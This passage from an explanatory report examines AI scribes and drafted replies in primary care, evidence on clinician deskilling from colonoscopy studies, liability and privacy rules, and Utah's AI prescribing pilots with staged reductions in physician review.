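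It would also use up most of the roughly 25 minutes a day that she gained from the scribe. That saving already accounts for the checking clinicians do now, so an extra 75 seconds per note would eliminate it. In a simulation cited in *For the record*, editing a draft took 4.5 minutes.

Drafted replies to patients have the same problem. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, almost every draft needed editing, and the time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a drafted reply may take longer than writing one, based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians.

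A practice can reduce the time spent on review by concentrating on the parts of a note where errors could do the most harm. Draper and colleagues recommend checking medications and details of the patient's personal circumstances, which scribes tend to leave out, and looking closely at plausible additions. A clinician could read the medication list and the plan word by word and skim the rest. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how many notes go unedited, so a health system can tell when its physicians are becoming less vigilant.

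### Do clinicians lose skills?

A clinician can overrule AI only if she could have done the work without it, and many physicians worry about losing that ability. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 88% were "very," "somewhat" or "mildly" concerned about skill loss, though that figure may include many who were only mildly concerned. Concern was greater among physicians with less than ten years in practice. The survey that Vaidya covered in November also found concern about AI's effect on newer employees.

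The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen. Two studies counted how many polyps doctors found once the software was off, and their results conflict.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom 6 were experienced |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443 without AI | 5,013, with and without AI |
| Comparison | Unassisted procedures in the three months before and after AI came into routine use | Before AI, during its use and after its removal |
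| What they counted | Procedures that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer | Procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Experienced doctors without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Inexperienced doctors without AI | – | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

The Polish study, which Sánchez summarizes, found a drop of about a fifth, but it was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Norwegian study, which was planned in advance and found no significant change in either group after the software was removed. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software but apparently didn't learn to find more without it.

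The Norwegian study is larger, but it doesn't rule out skill loss. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a drop of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. It also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm. AI helps most with small polyps, so doctors who have come to rely on it might start missing those first.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to primary care. Finding polyps is a visual skill, and a family physician who uses an AI scribe still talks to patients and examines them. But she might lose the thinking that happens while writing, when she notices that two symptoms don't fit together. A newly qualified clinician who has always had a scribe might never develop the habit. Sánchez looked for studies of how clinicians perform without AI after they have used it and found direct evidence only in the Polish study, so the question is still open for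 note-writing and diagnosis.

### Who is liable?

In the United States, the clinician who signs a note is generally responsible for its contents, even if software wrote it. Malpractice depends on whether she met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable clinician would have done. If she signs a note with the wrong dose and a patient takes that dose, blaming the AI scribe is a weak defense, because her job was to check the note. A practice is usually also liable for the negligence of clinicians it employs. An injured patient could try to sue the software company too, but the law on that is much less settled.

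Liability for suggestions is harder to predict because using AI is not yet part of the standard of care. Sánchez points out that a clinician might be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one.

Billing carries a separate risk because the federal False Claims Act covers false claims submitted to Medicare in "reckless disregard" of the truth, as well as deliberate fraud. A practice that submits AI-suggested codes without reviewing them could have trouble arguing that it took reasonable care.

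Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by Daniel Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims for the National Health Service in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the system made it. This is sensible legal advice, but it creates more documentation.

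Elation's clinicians may have little other evidence. A malpractice claim may arrive a year or more after the visit, and the company will usually have deleted the transcript by then.

### Recording, privacy and the rules on AI

Deleting recordings quickly protects patients' privacy. Under HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, a practice can let a scribe company process its visits if the company signs a contract to safeguard the data. HIPAA doesn't require separate consent to a recording, but state law may. Most states allow a recording if one person in the conversation, such as the clinician, agrees. About a dozen, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, generally require consent from everyone in the conversation, including a spouse who comes to the appointment, so asking only the patient may not be enough.

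The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review most of the software in Elation's survey. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes many record-keeping and administrative programs from regulation as medical devices. It also excludes some software that recommends treatments or diagnoses to clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This second exclusion rests on much the same idea as the 91%, that a clinician's ability to check is a sufficient safeguard. The experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that.

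Some states have their own rules. Since January 2025, California has required a disclaimer on AI-written messages to patients about clinical matters, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. Since September 2025, Texas has required clinicians who use AI in diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. Neither law can ensure that the review is careful. A California physician who only glances at an AI-drafted reply before sending it may avoid the disclaimer without making the message safer.

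### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing AI that prescribes with less and less human approval. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state had already let one company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. In October 2026, the state approved a pilot in which AI from another company, Nolla Health, issues new acne prescriptions, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) lists two other new pilots, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy care plans.

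Nolla's oversight loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews each decision afterward. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample, so most patients will get a prescription that no clinician ever reviews. This is not what the 91% of clinicians in Elation's survey had in mind.

The case for the pilot is that many people can't easily see a doctor. Someone with acne may have to wait weeks for an appointment or pay more for the visit than for the cream. The risk is fairly low because most skin treatments cause irritation at worst. If AI handles simple cases, clinicians also have more time for difficult ones, which matters in places with too few clinicians.

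Sampling may also catch problems that case-by-case approval misses. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone tested it independently. In that test, it missed two-thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw one alert at a time, so they couldn't judge how the system was doing overall. A reviewer who studies fifty of Nolla's prescriptions together might notice that the AI handles one type of patient badly, which a physician quickly approving them one by one might miss.

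The main argument against the pilot is that the first stage is too short to show that the AI is safe. Suppose that it makes a serious mistake with 3% of patients. The chance that none of the first 100 would be affected is

(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ = 5%

So even if the first stage produced no serious mistakes, the true rate could be nearly 3%. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, it could still be about 0.6%, or 60 patients in every 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the reviewing physician catches every mistake, which is optimistic given the experiments on automation bias.

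Reviewing a prescription after it is issued can't prevent the first dose, either. A rash that looks like acne might be something else, and some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients don't need an in-person visit, so a clinician may never examine the skin directly.

Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months from the launch and specifies that the state isn't endorsing Nolla's use of AI. It relaxes certain rules for the company but leaves in place other laws that generally still let patients seek compensation for physical harm.

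Companies are already planning to give AI more autonomy than this. *AI is coming for primary care* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that Oura, which makes health-tracking rings, plans to buy an AI-based primary care company. It also reports that some experts expect AI either to replace doctors or to let them manage more patients.

Renewing drugs for chronic conditions may be a harder test than treating acne, even though the prescription already exists. A clinician who renews a blood pressure drug can also ask about dizziness or notice that the patient has lost weight. The patient with diabetes in the earlier example mentioned her sore wrist only because she was there.
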